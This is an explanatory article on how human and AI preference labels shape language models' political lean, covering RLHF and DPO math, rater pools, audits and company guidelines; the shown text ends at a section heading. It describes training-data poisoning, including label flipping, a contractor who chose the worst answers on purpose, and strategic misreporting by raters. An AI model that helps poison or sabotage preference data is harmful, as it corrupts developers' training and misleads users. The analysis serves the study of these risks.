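# Political bias and data poisoning in human preference data

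## How ratings train a language model, and who gives them

Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini first train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This base model can continue almost any passage, including a false or abusive one. The developers then tune it on judgements about its answers. A rater, who may be a person or another AI system, compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The record of that choice is called a preference label. The best-known way to use these labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

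The labels shape a model's tone, helpfulness and refusals. They can also shape how it handles abortion, immigration or taxes, where nobody can look up the right answer and another reasonable rater might make the opposite choice. Political bias enters the data when the labels favour one side's answers more than the public would. Data poisoning, a separate problem, occurs when someone puts false or planted examples into the training data to change what the model does.

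### From the rater's screen to a score

In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, published by the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) reported that OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads what the user typed, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of answers from ChatGPT. Under the instruction guide, answers should be helpful, accurate, clear and "appropriately warm". The contractors also steer ChatGPT away from flattery. The dashboard hides the username, but it sometimes shows a summary of the user's earlier chats and, in some cases, where the user may live.

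OpenAI has not published details of what it does with these ratings, but the standard method is public. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, explains that raters often compare two responses on a scale of five or eight points, from A being "much better" to B being "much better". Training usually starts by reducing this mark to a choice of A or B, which discards the strength of the preference. A rater who slightly preferred A and a rater who found B outrageous therefore leave the same label.

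If several raters judge the same pair, the developer also has to combine their answers. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes passing on a single yes or no from passing on the percentage of raters who said yes. Majority rule gives the same result for a 51 to 49 split as for a 99 to 1 split.

The labels then train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. It is usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, published in 1952:

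P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and r_A − r_B is the reward gap. If the scores are equal, the formula gives 50 percent. If 70 of 100 raters choose A, the gap that matches their choices is the natural logarithm of 70/30, or about 0.85. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible, so with enough labels on this pair the gap settles near 0.85. Adding ten points to both scores would not change the probability, because the formula depends only on the gap.

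Lambert, in *Lecture 2* of a course on the same subject, calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". The formula treats every label as a noisy reading of one shared set of scores, so on political questions it can hide a split between groups of raters. The 70 percent might come from 100 people who all mildly prefer A, or from 70 who would always choose A and 30 who would always choose B. The gap is 0.85 in both cases. The reward model learns only the pooled preference, meaning the share of all raters, regardless of group, who choose one answer over another.

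The reward model is built to score answers that no rater has seen, so a bias in a few thousand labels can affect answers to prompts that appear nowhere in the data.

### From a score to a changed model

In RLHF the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left unchecked, this process would push the model towards odd text that happens to score well, in regions where the reward model is unreliable. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which is typically a base model that has already learned from example conversations. Training maximises

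average reward − beta × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Beta is a number the developer chooses, and a smaller beta means a weaker penalty.

This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point. For any answer to a given prompt,

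new probability is proportional to old probability × exp(r / beta)

Tuning multiplies the odds of answer A against answer B by exp(reward gap / beta). The table shows how often the tuned model would give A rather than B if the starting model was equally likely to give either.

| Raters who choose A | Reward gap | Model chooses A, beta = 1 | Model chooses A, beta = 0.5 | Model chooses A, beta = 0.1 |
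| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 70% | 84% | over 99.9% |

With beta at 1, the model reproduces the split among the raters. With beta at 0.1, a common setting in practice, a modest majority becomes near-unanimity, and a five-point shift among the raters moves the model by 38 points. These figures assume that the reward model fits the labels perfectly and that training reaches the optimum. Real training falls short of both, but a weak penalty still amplifies whatever majority the labels contain.

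The old probability in the rule can limit the raters' influence. If the starting model gives answer A once for every 999 times it gives B, a 55 percent majority for A raises its share from 0.1 percent to only about 0.7 percent, even with beta at 0.1. Raters have the most influence where the starting model gave both answers about equally often, and much less where its training text had made one answer far more likely.

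Direct preference optimization, or DPO, has the same goal but doesn't need a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues invert the rule that derives the tuned model's probabilities from the scores, so that the scores are derived from the probabilities. An answer's score then equals beta times the logarithm of (new probability / old probability), plus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between scores, so the shared term cancels, leaving an equation that contains only the labels and the language model. The developer can then train the model directly on the labels, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the starting model and the rejected answer less likely. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler implementation and more stable training among the advantages.

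Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO weights each label by how wrong the model currently is about that pair. A label that contradicts the model's current ranking gets more weight than one that confirms it. The weight is the same whether the rater holds an unusual opinion or is lying.

### Who rates

Contractors do much of the paid work, and outside firms usually employ them. Project Lily is part of a larger operation. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, cites an internal document to report that OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, notes that Anthropic also has people review chats from users who opt in, and that Google's Gemini displays a notice that humans review some saved chats.

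*Hidden humans make artificial intelligence*, an undated summary by the campaign group Privacy International, describes poorly paid raters working through subcontractors such as Appen, mostly in the global South but with thousands in the United States. Developers now also buy the judgement of professionals. The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) reports in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) that the data company Mercor has had both OpenAI and Anthropic as clients and says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Many of these workers do much more than choose between two answers, writing model answers and long lists of criteria for a good one. One of them, a former journalist, never learned whose AI she was training, because managers referred only to "the client".

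Lower-paid raters still do some of this work, alongside raters with better credentials. The Communications Workers of America surveyed 160 American data workers for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. They reported median pay of $15 an hour and 29 paid hours a week, and 87 percent said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. The survey covers data work in general, including rating search results, and its sample is too small to describe the whole industry. But it suggests that some strange-looking labels come from tired or confused people with no political motive.

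Ordinary users also give ratings when they press thumbs up or thumbs down, or choose between two answers shown side by side. Lambert cautions that these clicks do not always train the next model, since some companies use them only to compare models. Users choose whether to rate, and nobody trains them or checks their work.

AI raters are the cheapest. A developer gives a language model a written list of criteria and has it choose between answers. The instructions can also include a persona prompt, which tells the AI rater to judge as a certain kind of person would, such as a conservative retiree. Many newer teams use no human data because it is slow and expensive to collect. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI labels is unknown for the latest commercial models. Even the share attributed to humans is uncertain, because contractors have lost their jobs for secretly using AI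 to do the rating.

There is almost no public information about these raters' politics. No major developer appears to publish how the raters behind its commercial models vote or where they place themselves politically. Companies have occasionally released their instructions to raters. OpenAI published its full rater guide for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022 and later deleted it, according to Lambert's *Lecture 8*. Lambert recovered a copy. Such instructions show what a company asked for, but outsiders can't check whether it got that without the labels, which they don't have. Lambert lists "who labels?" among the field's open questions. Coyne finds that technical reports often give only partial reasons, or none, for how raters were chosen and pooled.

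General disclosure is not improving either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers each year on how much they reveal, reports that the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though some of the drop may reflect new indicators and newly included companies. Still, anyone who wants to know whether a commercial chatbot's raters lean left or right has to infer it from experiments on other data or from the finished model's behaviour.

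### Three sources of skew

Preference data can be politically biased even when every rater answers sincerely. Raters with different politics have different opinions, and the group a company hires may not resemble the public. The bias comes from how the company recruits raters and combines their labels.

With simulated personas, a developer uses an AI rater in place of the people whose views it wants. The bias here comes from poor imitation. An AI rater playing a conservative may choose what a caricature of a conservative would choose, and it can do so a million times at almost no cost.

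Deliberate poisoning requires a hostile rater, who gives insincere labels to change the model, or an intruder who tampers with the labels later. The simplest form is the label flip, which makes the rejected answer count as the preferred one. One contractor who had worked on models for various AI companies told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst answers on purpose, as sabotage, and at other times chose at random. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating.

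Unrepresentative recruitment, inaccurate AI raters and sabotage can all have the same effect on a model. Suppose 100 labels split evenly between A and B. The share for A could rise to 55% because the vendor recruited a few more people who sincerely prefer A, because AI raters exaggerated their assigned personas, or because someone flipped five labels. In each case the reward gap is 0.20, and the tuned model shifts by the same amount. The remedies differ, though. Recruiting more widely does not stop a saboteur, and a filter that removes suspicious labels may remove those of an honest minority.

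Researchers disagree about which of these deserves the most attention, and some would say none of them does. Those who compare chatbots' opinions with public surveys often focus on the raters' politics, because they think a model tuned on a narrow group's ratings will come to express that group's views. Others have looked for political lean in base models, or in reward models whose training labels had no political content. They argue that the training text, the developer's written rules and the tuning process matter more than the raters' beliefs. Security researchers who study attacks on training data worry less about the raters' average views than about a few hostile raters, who could move a model further by concentrating on one topic than thousands of honest raters who merely disagree.

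## The view that raters' politics shape the model

On this view, the raters' politics shape the model because a reward model learns only their pooled preferences. Whoever recruits the raters decides whose preferences are included. If liberals and conservatives prefer different answers, the recruiter therefore chooses the model's politics, perhaps without meaning to.

In a March 2023 interview, Lex Fridman asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether a model's bias could be separated from that of the company's employees. Altman replied that the bias he was "most nervous about" was that of the human raters (The Singju Post, *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*). He added that choosing the raters was the part OpenAI understood least well, and that the company was still working out how to verify that its sample was representative.

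Coyne notes that after hiring raters, developers still decide how to word the instructions and whether to drop raters who give too many unexpected answers. Either decision can change whose opinions reach the model. In Coyne's view, how much this matters depends on the raters' role. If they are hired to apply the company's own judgement to cases it has no time for, their politics is a source of error and the company may overrule them. Raters who stand in for the public have authority only if they are a random or representative sample of it.

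### One question and three pools of raters

Suppose raters compare two answers to a user who asks whether the government should raise the minimum wage. Answer A argues for raising it and answer B argues against. In this hypothetical, liberals choose A 80 percent of the time and conservatives choose it 30 percent of the time. The arithmetic works the same way for any pair of answers.

In a pool of 70 percent liberals and 30 percent conservatives, the share of labels favouring A is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 65 percent. The matching reward gap is the natural logarithm of 65/35, about 0.62. The table repeats the calculation for two other pools. Its figures assume that the starting model gives A and B equally often and that training reaches the optimum with beta at 0.1.

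| Liberals / conservatives in the pool | Labels favouring A | Reward gap | Tuned model chooses A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 / 30 | 65% | 0.62 | 99.8% |
| 50 / 50 | 55% | 0.20 | 88% |
| 30 / 70 | 45% | −0.20 | 12% |

Each rater's opinions stay the same from the first row to the last, but replacing 40 of every 100 raters moves the labels by 20 points and the model by almost 88.

The evenly divided pool doesn't produce a neutral model either, because liberals in this example agree with each other more than conservatives do. The labels split evenly only when the pool is 40 percent liberal. A company that balanced its raters by party, or weighted their labels as if it had, would still get a model that argued for the rise about seven times in eight.

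### Why a narrow majority takes over

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put the amplification in a form that makes its size easy to see. For two answers, their result amounts to

new odds of A = old odds of A × (share choosing A / share choosing B)^(1/beta)

With beta at 0.1, the exponent is 10. A 55 to 45 split is a ratio of 1.22, and raising that to the tenth power gives odds of about 7.4 to one, or the 88 percent in the table. According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically set beta between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, the exponent is 100, and the same 55 percent majority would produce odds of roughly 500 million to one.

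The cause is the training objective, which rewards high scores and has no term for matching the raters' split. In the evenly divided pool, A scores 0.20 more than B, so going from an even mix of answers to A every time raises the average reward by 0.10. The drift penalty for that change is beta times the logarithm of 2, or about 0.07 when beta is 0.1. Always giving A is therefore better than giving it half the time, and giving A 88 percent of the time is the best compromise between reward and penalty. When beta is 1, the penalty for always giving A would be 0.69, far more than the gain, so the model keeps to the raters' split.

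Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider tuning without a drift penalty, where a 51 percent majority is enough for the model to give the majority's answer every time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) includes the same result as a theorem. Xiao and colleagues call it "preference collapse" when a minority's preferences almost disappear from the model's answers. They emphasise that the bias persists even if the reward model captures the raters' preferences perfectly. Collecting more labels from the same pool would not fix it, because the minority's preferences are lost during tuning.

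Some of this amplification is useful because following the majority filters out error. Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagreed on 37 percent of comparisons in the public dataset they used, and that much of the disagreement was probably random error. But the same exponent applies to a political minority's preferences as to mistaken clicks.

### What weakens the effect in practice

Stopping training early leaves the model between its starting point and the figures in the table. Xiao and colleagues infer from public statements that OpenAI has done this. They point out that early stopping cannot remove the bias entirely, because training still moves the model toward a skewed target.

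A larger beta also helps. At 0.5, the three pools would produce models that choose A about 78, 60 and 40 percent of the time. But a larger beta holds the model closer to its starting point on every subject, including those where the raters were correcting real faults. Slocum and colleagues therefore split the penalty into two parts, with one setting for closeness to the starting model and another for the variety of answers. In theory, the second setting can make the model reproduce the raters' split. When they tried the method on a seven-billion-parameter language model, quality began to fall as variety increased, and the best results came from a setting between the usual one and full proportionality.

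The raters may also see an answer that both sides can accept. If an answer C sets out both cases and 60 percent of the evenly divided pool prefer it to A, then about 65 percent must prefer it to B for the scores to be consistent. With beta at 0.1 and all three answers equally likely before tuning, the tuned model would give C about 98 percent of the time. The same exponent that turns a slight liberal majority into a one-sided model would here produce an even-handed one, but only if C was among the answers the raters saw.

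### When the majority's favourite loses

With three or more answers, a reward model can rank another answer above the one that a majority of raters like best. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what a reward model learns when the labels depend on "hidden context", which is information the model cannot observe, such as who the rater is. They proved that standard preference learning then ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the share of raters who choose it over another answer, averaged across all the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited labels spread evenly over every pair of answers.

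A hypothetical group of 60 liberals and 40 conservatives ranks the three minimum-wage answers. The liberals all rank the case for a rise first, the balanced answer second and the case against last. The conservatives all rank the balanced answer first, the case against second and the case for last.

| Answer | Chosen over A | Chosen over B | Chosen over C | Borda count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
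| A (for a rise) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B (against a rise) | 40% | – | 0% | 20% |
| C (both cases) | 40% | 100% | – | 70% |

Sixty of the 100 raters prefer A to either alternative, but fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these labels puts C's score about 0.31 above A's. At beta 0.1, the tuned model would then give C about 95 percent of the time. C scores higher because all the raters prefer it to B, a preference that has no bearing on whether they like it more than A. If the developer removed B from the data, the model would give A about 98 percent of the time. So whoever chooses which answers to compare has some power over the result, as does whoever recruits the raters.

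Borda count favours the compromise here, but it can also override a minority with a great deal at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school pupils on applying to college. Most of the users who rate it come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that leaving the grant out benefits each of 80 users by one point and harms each of the other 20 by ten. The average user is then 1.2 points worse off, but leaving the grant out still wins the comparison 80 to 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. They also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

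The ranking matches the average benefit when raters' differences behave like random noise, independent and similar in size for every answer. Political differences rarely behave this way. For example, a rater who likes the case for a higher minimum wage more than most people do will usually like the case against it less.

Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that Borda count also gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences. Suppose the 60 liberals, who want A to win, falsely marked B as better than C, a comparison they care less about. C's count would drop from 70 to 40 percent and A would win. This incentive makes it harder to distinguish an honest partisan from a hostile rater.

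Their experiment on real labels supports the basic claim about pools, although it was not about politics. Using a public dataset from Anthropic, they trained one reward model on labels for helpfulness, another on labels for harmlessness and a third on both sets. They tested all three on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52 percent of the time, the harmlessness model 4 percent and the mixed model 25 percent.

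### Whose opinions do the models express?

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) made the worry about raters measurable in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. For each question, they compared the probability the model assigned to each option with the share of Americans who chose it, both overall and in 60 demographic groups. A score of 1 meant a perfect match, and on a scale such as "a great deal" to "not at all", near misses lowered the score less than distant ones.

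OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.773 for how closely it matched conservatives and 0.774 for liberals. The later text-davinci-003, which OpenAI tuned with RLHF, scored 0.683 and 0.721, a worse match for both groups, especially conservatives. OpenAI's tuned models generally came closest to people who were liberal, well educated and well paid. The raters OpenAI described for InstructGPT were mostly young, White or Southeast Asian, and college-educated, and almost none were over 65. Americans over 65 were among the groups that all nine models matched poorly.

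The tuned model's answers were also far more uniform than those of any real group. It typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single option. It did this for approval of Joe Biden, on which actual Democrats were more divided. The amplification formula predicts this pattern. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) cites other researchers' similar finding that models tuned with RLHF can express a limited range of political views.

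The resemblance to the InstructGPT raters is weaker evidence. Santurkar and colleagues caution that it doesn't show who rated OpenAI's commercial models, because the data and raters behind those models aren't public. The answers from AI21's tuned model stayed close to those of the base models, so tuning on human feedback didn't always bring a liberal shift. Even text-davinci-003's answers on religion were closer to those of conservatives. These models are also several generations old.

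Later audits have tested reward models, which are trained directly on raters' judgments. In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) examined nine reward models using PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people from around the world rated chatbot answers and described themselves. The researchers turned each person's ratings into pairs of answers and counted how often each model preferred the answer that person had rated higher. They measured the gap in agreement between the best-matched and worst-matched groups for nine attributes, including age, education and religion. Depending on the reward model, the gap was 8 to 16 percentage points for religion, 3 to 8 for location and 1 to 6 for gender.

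Li and colleagues suspect that uneven pools of raters are to blame. Their best evidence comes from two reward models built on the same base model but trained on different preference data. One had a religious gap of 14.9 points and the other 9.9. This difference fits the view that labels matter, but it doesn't show anything about the people who gave them.

Politics was not one of the nine attributes, so the audit supports the view only by analogy. The religious gaps may also look larger than they are, because there were many religions, some represented by only a few people, and the best and worst matches can be far apart by chance. One reward model's gap of 10.1 points was not statistically significant.

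In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) did include politics when comparing seven reward models with PRISM participants and with answers to 493 of the Pew questions. The choice of reward model affected the overall match more than demographic group did. But the ranking of groups from best to worst matched was largely similar across reward models. For political party, the average correlation between these rankings was 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. People with more extreme ideologies tended to rank low.

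This consistency could mean that the raters behind different reward models had similar politics, or that the reward models shared some other influence, such as their training text. The reward models most closely matched people from the American South with less formal education, which makes the first explanation harder to accept. These people are almost the opposite of the educated liberals whom OpenAI's tuned models had resembled, and nobody has shown that such people supplied the labels. Separating the two explanations requires changing the raters while keeping the base model fixed, as Ali and colleagues do by fine-tuning models on the ratings of different social groups.

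## The view that other causes outweigh the raters

Some researchers doubt that the raters' opinions explain much of a finished model's political lean. They point instead to the base model's training text, labels about plain facts, the company's own rules, and labels that don't reflect a settled opinion.

### The same labels on different base models

Researchers can separate the effect of the labels from other causes by keeping the labels fixed and changing the model that learns from them. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. They were following up an odd earlier result about two reward models, one built on each, that a developer had trained on the same preference data. When researchers had both score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in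 one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma version gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom".

Christian and colleagues then tested ten leading reward models on 54 versions of the question, half of which asked for the worst thing instead. They used two lists of words compiled by psychologists: agency words, which concern individual achievement (such as "success"), and communion words, which concern relationships (such as "family"). For the positive questions, agency words ranked higher with the Llama-based reward models, and communion words ranked higher with the Gemma-based ones. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing.

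Those ten reward models had not all learned from the same labels, so the researchers also trained their own with identical data and settings. On a set of about 77,000 labels, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models narrowed at first, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. With a second dataset, the researchers varied the number of labels and found that it took roughly 100,000 to bring the two close together. Even that many did not bring reward models built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, close to the Llama ones.

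The starting models were chat versions that Meta and Google had already tuned, so earlier raters might have caused some of the difference. But the untuned versions showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to the words, which makes the original training a more likely source.

Agency and communion don't correspond to left and right, but the researchers also tested words for five moral values that psychologists use to compare liberals with conservatives. Words for authority and fairness scored higher with Llama, and words for care, loyalty and sanctity scored higher with Gemma. Psychologists usually associate care and fairness with liberals, and the other three more with conservatives, so each model family had a mixture of both. Base models can evidently pass on different values without passing on a partisan leaning.

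If a reward model inherits a political lean, that lean can add to the one the tuned model already gets from the starting model's probabilities. Suppose a starting model gives answer A 70 percent of the time and the raters split evenly. A reward model that matched the raters exactly would have a reward gap of zero and leave the 70 percent unchanged. If it instead kept a gap of 0.1 in A's favour from its base model, then with beta at 0.1 the tuned model would give A 86 percent of the time.

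### Partisan text before and after tuning

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) looked for partisanship directly by comparing Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after tuning. In earlier work, Tam had run 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through the tuned version and recorded its internal activity. A statistical model fitted to those recordings, called a probe, could tell the parties apart. Given one tweet from each party, it would score the Republican one higher about 93 percent of the time.

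For the new study, Tam gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences and used the probe to score the models' internal activity. The sentences ranged from "Abortion access in America should be..." to "The best way to cook a steak is...". Scores ran from −0.5 to 1.253 in the base model, a range of 1.753, and from −0.011 to 0.388 in the tuned model, less than a quarter of that range. One sentence, about the conservative Heritage Foundation, produced the base model's highest score, but the standard deviation, which depends less on extremes, also fell by about 70 percent.

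Tuning also changed the completions. The base model could write as a partisan of either side, depending on the prompt. It finished the Heritage Foundation sentence in the foundation's own voice and wrote as "we" for the American Civil Liberties Union. It called abortion access a right and described Medicare for All (a proposal for universal public health insurance) as a disaster. The tuned model described both organisations from the outside and summarised the policy questions neutrally.

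Tam also pushed the models' internal activity towards particular partisan themes as they wrote. The base model's text shifted towards those themes, while the tuned model's stayed balanced. In the earlier work, though, pushing along the whole direction that separates the parties had made the tuned model write partisan text. Tam concludes that tuning had disconnected the partisan structure from the model's ordinary output without removing it.

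The probe's scores are weaker evidence for this than the completions. Tam trained the probe only on the tuned model and acknowledges that its scores for the base model can't be read as Republican or Democratic. The study also covers only one model, which Meta had tuned with both example answers and preference labels, so it can't show which of the two narrowed the range. Tuning changed this model's political writing a great deal, so the study doesn't show that feedback is weak either. But the change was towards balance, and the partisan material appears to have been in the model before any rater saw an answer.

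Tam uses the result to question the left lean that other researchers have found. Many of them gave models questionnaires that offer only "agree" or "disagree", which forces a model that would normally present both sides to pick one. But when Brookings, a Washington think tank, gave political quizzes to seven chatbots, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer.

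### A political lean from labels about facts

Labels can make a reward model politically biased even when they have nothing to do with politics. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets, including school-style science questions and facts from Wikipedia, and three sizes of the open model Pythia, for 12 combinations. They searched the datasets for political content and removed what they found, which was about 2 percent of one dataset and less than 1 percent of each of the others.

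The researchers then had these reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements had the higher average score. The lean usually grew with model size.

One explanation for the lean is that the left-leaning statement is closer to the scientific consensus on some topics. That might explain why the lean was among the strongest on climate change, but it hardly explains why it was also strong on labour unions. On taxes, the right-leaning statements scored higher. The researchers also checked whether false statements and right-leaning ones shared a style, such as using "not" more often. A simple model that learned only from short sequences of words reproduced the lean on one dataset, which consisted of AI-written basic facts, but not on the other three.

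Fulay and colleagues leave the source of the lean open, though they suggest that a model may learn during its original training which issues are politically charged. GPT-3.5 also wrote the political statements, and it may have made one side's case sound better. But nobody's opinion of taxes or unions decided which answers counted as true, so the study makes a reward model's left lean weaker evidence that its raters lean left. This applies even to the three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences, in which the researchers found a similar lean.

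### What the company asks for

Chatbots from different companies can answer the same political question very differently. In the Washington Post article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) asked six models more than two dozen questions and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The table gives the share of each model's answers that contained only left-leaning arguments, as listed in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

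| Model | Company | Only left-leaning arguments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 70% |
| Arya | Gab | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 7% |

The OpenAI model, which powered ChatGPT, endorsed abolishing the electoral college and raising taxes on the wealthy. It gave exclusively right-leaning arguments in only one answer. Gemini presented both sides in 93 percent of its answers, even when asked whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources.

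OpenAI said it could not replicate the test's findings, and Anthropic said that people rarely use Claude this way and that it normally has more room for context. Gemini managed to give both sides within the same 30-word limit, though the limit does make that harder. The questions were also open-ended, so questionnaires that force a choice can't be the only cause of the lean in the other models' answers.

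Most chatbots learn from large collections of internet text that probably overlap heavily, so the 73-point gap between OpenAI and Google suggests that each company's own decisions matter a lot. Google says it designed Gemini to give balanced answers. But the companies may also have chosen different training text or hired different raters, and the Post's test can't separate these causes.

Chatbots don't always lean the way their companies intend, either. Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built its chatbot Arya on "Christian values and conservative principles", yet Arya gave a left-leaning argument 12 times as often as a right-leaning one. Elon Musk promotes Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots, but its one-sided answers also came from the left more often than from the right. The Decoder suggests that Grok learned from the same data as its competitors, or even from their answers.

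Some companies have given raters written instructions on political content. Business Insider reported in February 2025 that xAI told the people rating Grok's answers, in a training document, to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". The document's sample prompts included a question about whether it is possible to be racist against white people.

Apple's case is more disputed. 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes* describes a Politico investigation into Transperfect, a subcontractor whose workers judge answers from Apple's AI. According to Politico, Apple revised its guidelines on diversity programmes, vaccines, elections and Donald Trump after Trump won the 2024 election. MobileSyrup (2025) adds that the new version called for greater care on such subjects. Apple and Transperfect deny that the policy changed, but AppleInsider notes that they did not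 deny updating the guidelines regularly.

Instructions like these can make a rater's own politics matter less. A liberal who follows a rule against "woke" answers gives the same label as a conservative who agrees with the rule. If every rater followed the rule perfectly, replacing liberals with conservatives, as in the minimum-wage example, would not change the labels. But raters may disagree about what counts as "woke", and neither company has published the labels that would show how closely its raters followed the rules.

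A company can also change a model's political answers by editing its system prompt, the instructions the company places before every conversation. This requires no new labels from raters and no new training. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported that xAI had changed Grok's system prompt to tell it to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. The New York Times tested Grok before and after edits of this kind. Grok's answers on money and government tended to move right, while those on social questions often stayed left, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers*.

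### Labels with no opinion behind them

Even a balanced group of raters would not represent public opinion if many of their ratings expressed no opinion. Political scientists have known since the 1960s that people who answer the same survey question months apart often give unrelated answers, because they never had a settled view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings used to train AI also reflect no settled view.

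In PRISM, the international dataset of chatbot ratings, some people rated nearly the same exchange twice. In about 20 percent of 683 such pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One rater scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

Of the inconsistent pairs, 44 involved identical text. The researchers judged that 25 of these reflected no real preference and 14 a preference that the rater had made up on the spot. They attributed only one to a real but unsettled opinion, in a case where a chatbot agreed with a user's statement about people who lead insurrections. These judgments are interpretations, since nobody asked the raters why their scores had changed.

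To test whether inconsistency affects the overall result, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people score how harmful requests to a chatbot would be. They measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, compared with a random selection of that rater's scores. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. Removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority judgement of whether a request was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts.

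That figure probably overstates the effect of noise. In simulations with five raters per prompt, using only the steadier half flipped 17 prompts, but using only the less steady half still flipped 11. Some flips may therefore come from removing raters from a small panel, regardless of which ones are removed. The measure also penalises raters who carefully distinguish mild from severe requests within a theme, because their scores vary a lot. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing such raters would produce a better reward model.

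They found that raters' politics did not predict inconsistency, and neither did their age or education. If the noise is also random, it does little to weaken a political majority. Suppose 55 percent of raters prefer answer A, but a fifth of all labels are coin tosses. The share of labels favouring A falls to 54 percent, and with beta at 0.1 and an evenly split starting model, the tuned model still gives A 83 percent of the time instead of 88. Noise would have to favour one side to outweigh the raters' opinions. The harm scores suggest that it sometimes can, but nobody has shown this for political answers.

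### The same groups come out ahead

Elle's comparison of seven reward models gives some support to both sides. Agreement with PRISM participants as a whole ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across the models. The reward model mattered more than the demographic group, which fits the view that how a company builds its model matters most.

Each company's choices alone don't easily explain why the reward models ranked groups so similarly. On the Pew survey questions, the average correlation between their rankings of all the groups was 0.67. It reached 0.91 for income groups and was close to zero for citizenship.

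The measure of agreement may also contribute to the shared ranking, besides similar raters or similar training text. A reward model whose scores are spread fairly evenly across the options will look closest to a group whose members disagree among themselves, whichever options the model and the group favour. People with extreme ideologies tend to answer more alike, which could help explain why they ranked low.

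Elle also tried telling the seven reward models whose opinions to reflect, for example by adding a short self-description to the prompt. This barely changed the opinions the models had acquired in training, and most of them matched the target group better without the extra text. The seven were mostly small models from 2023, and larger ones may follow such instructions better.

### How a smaller cause can still matter

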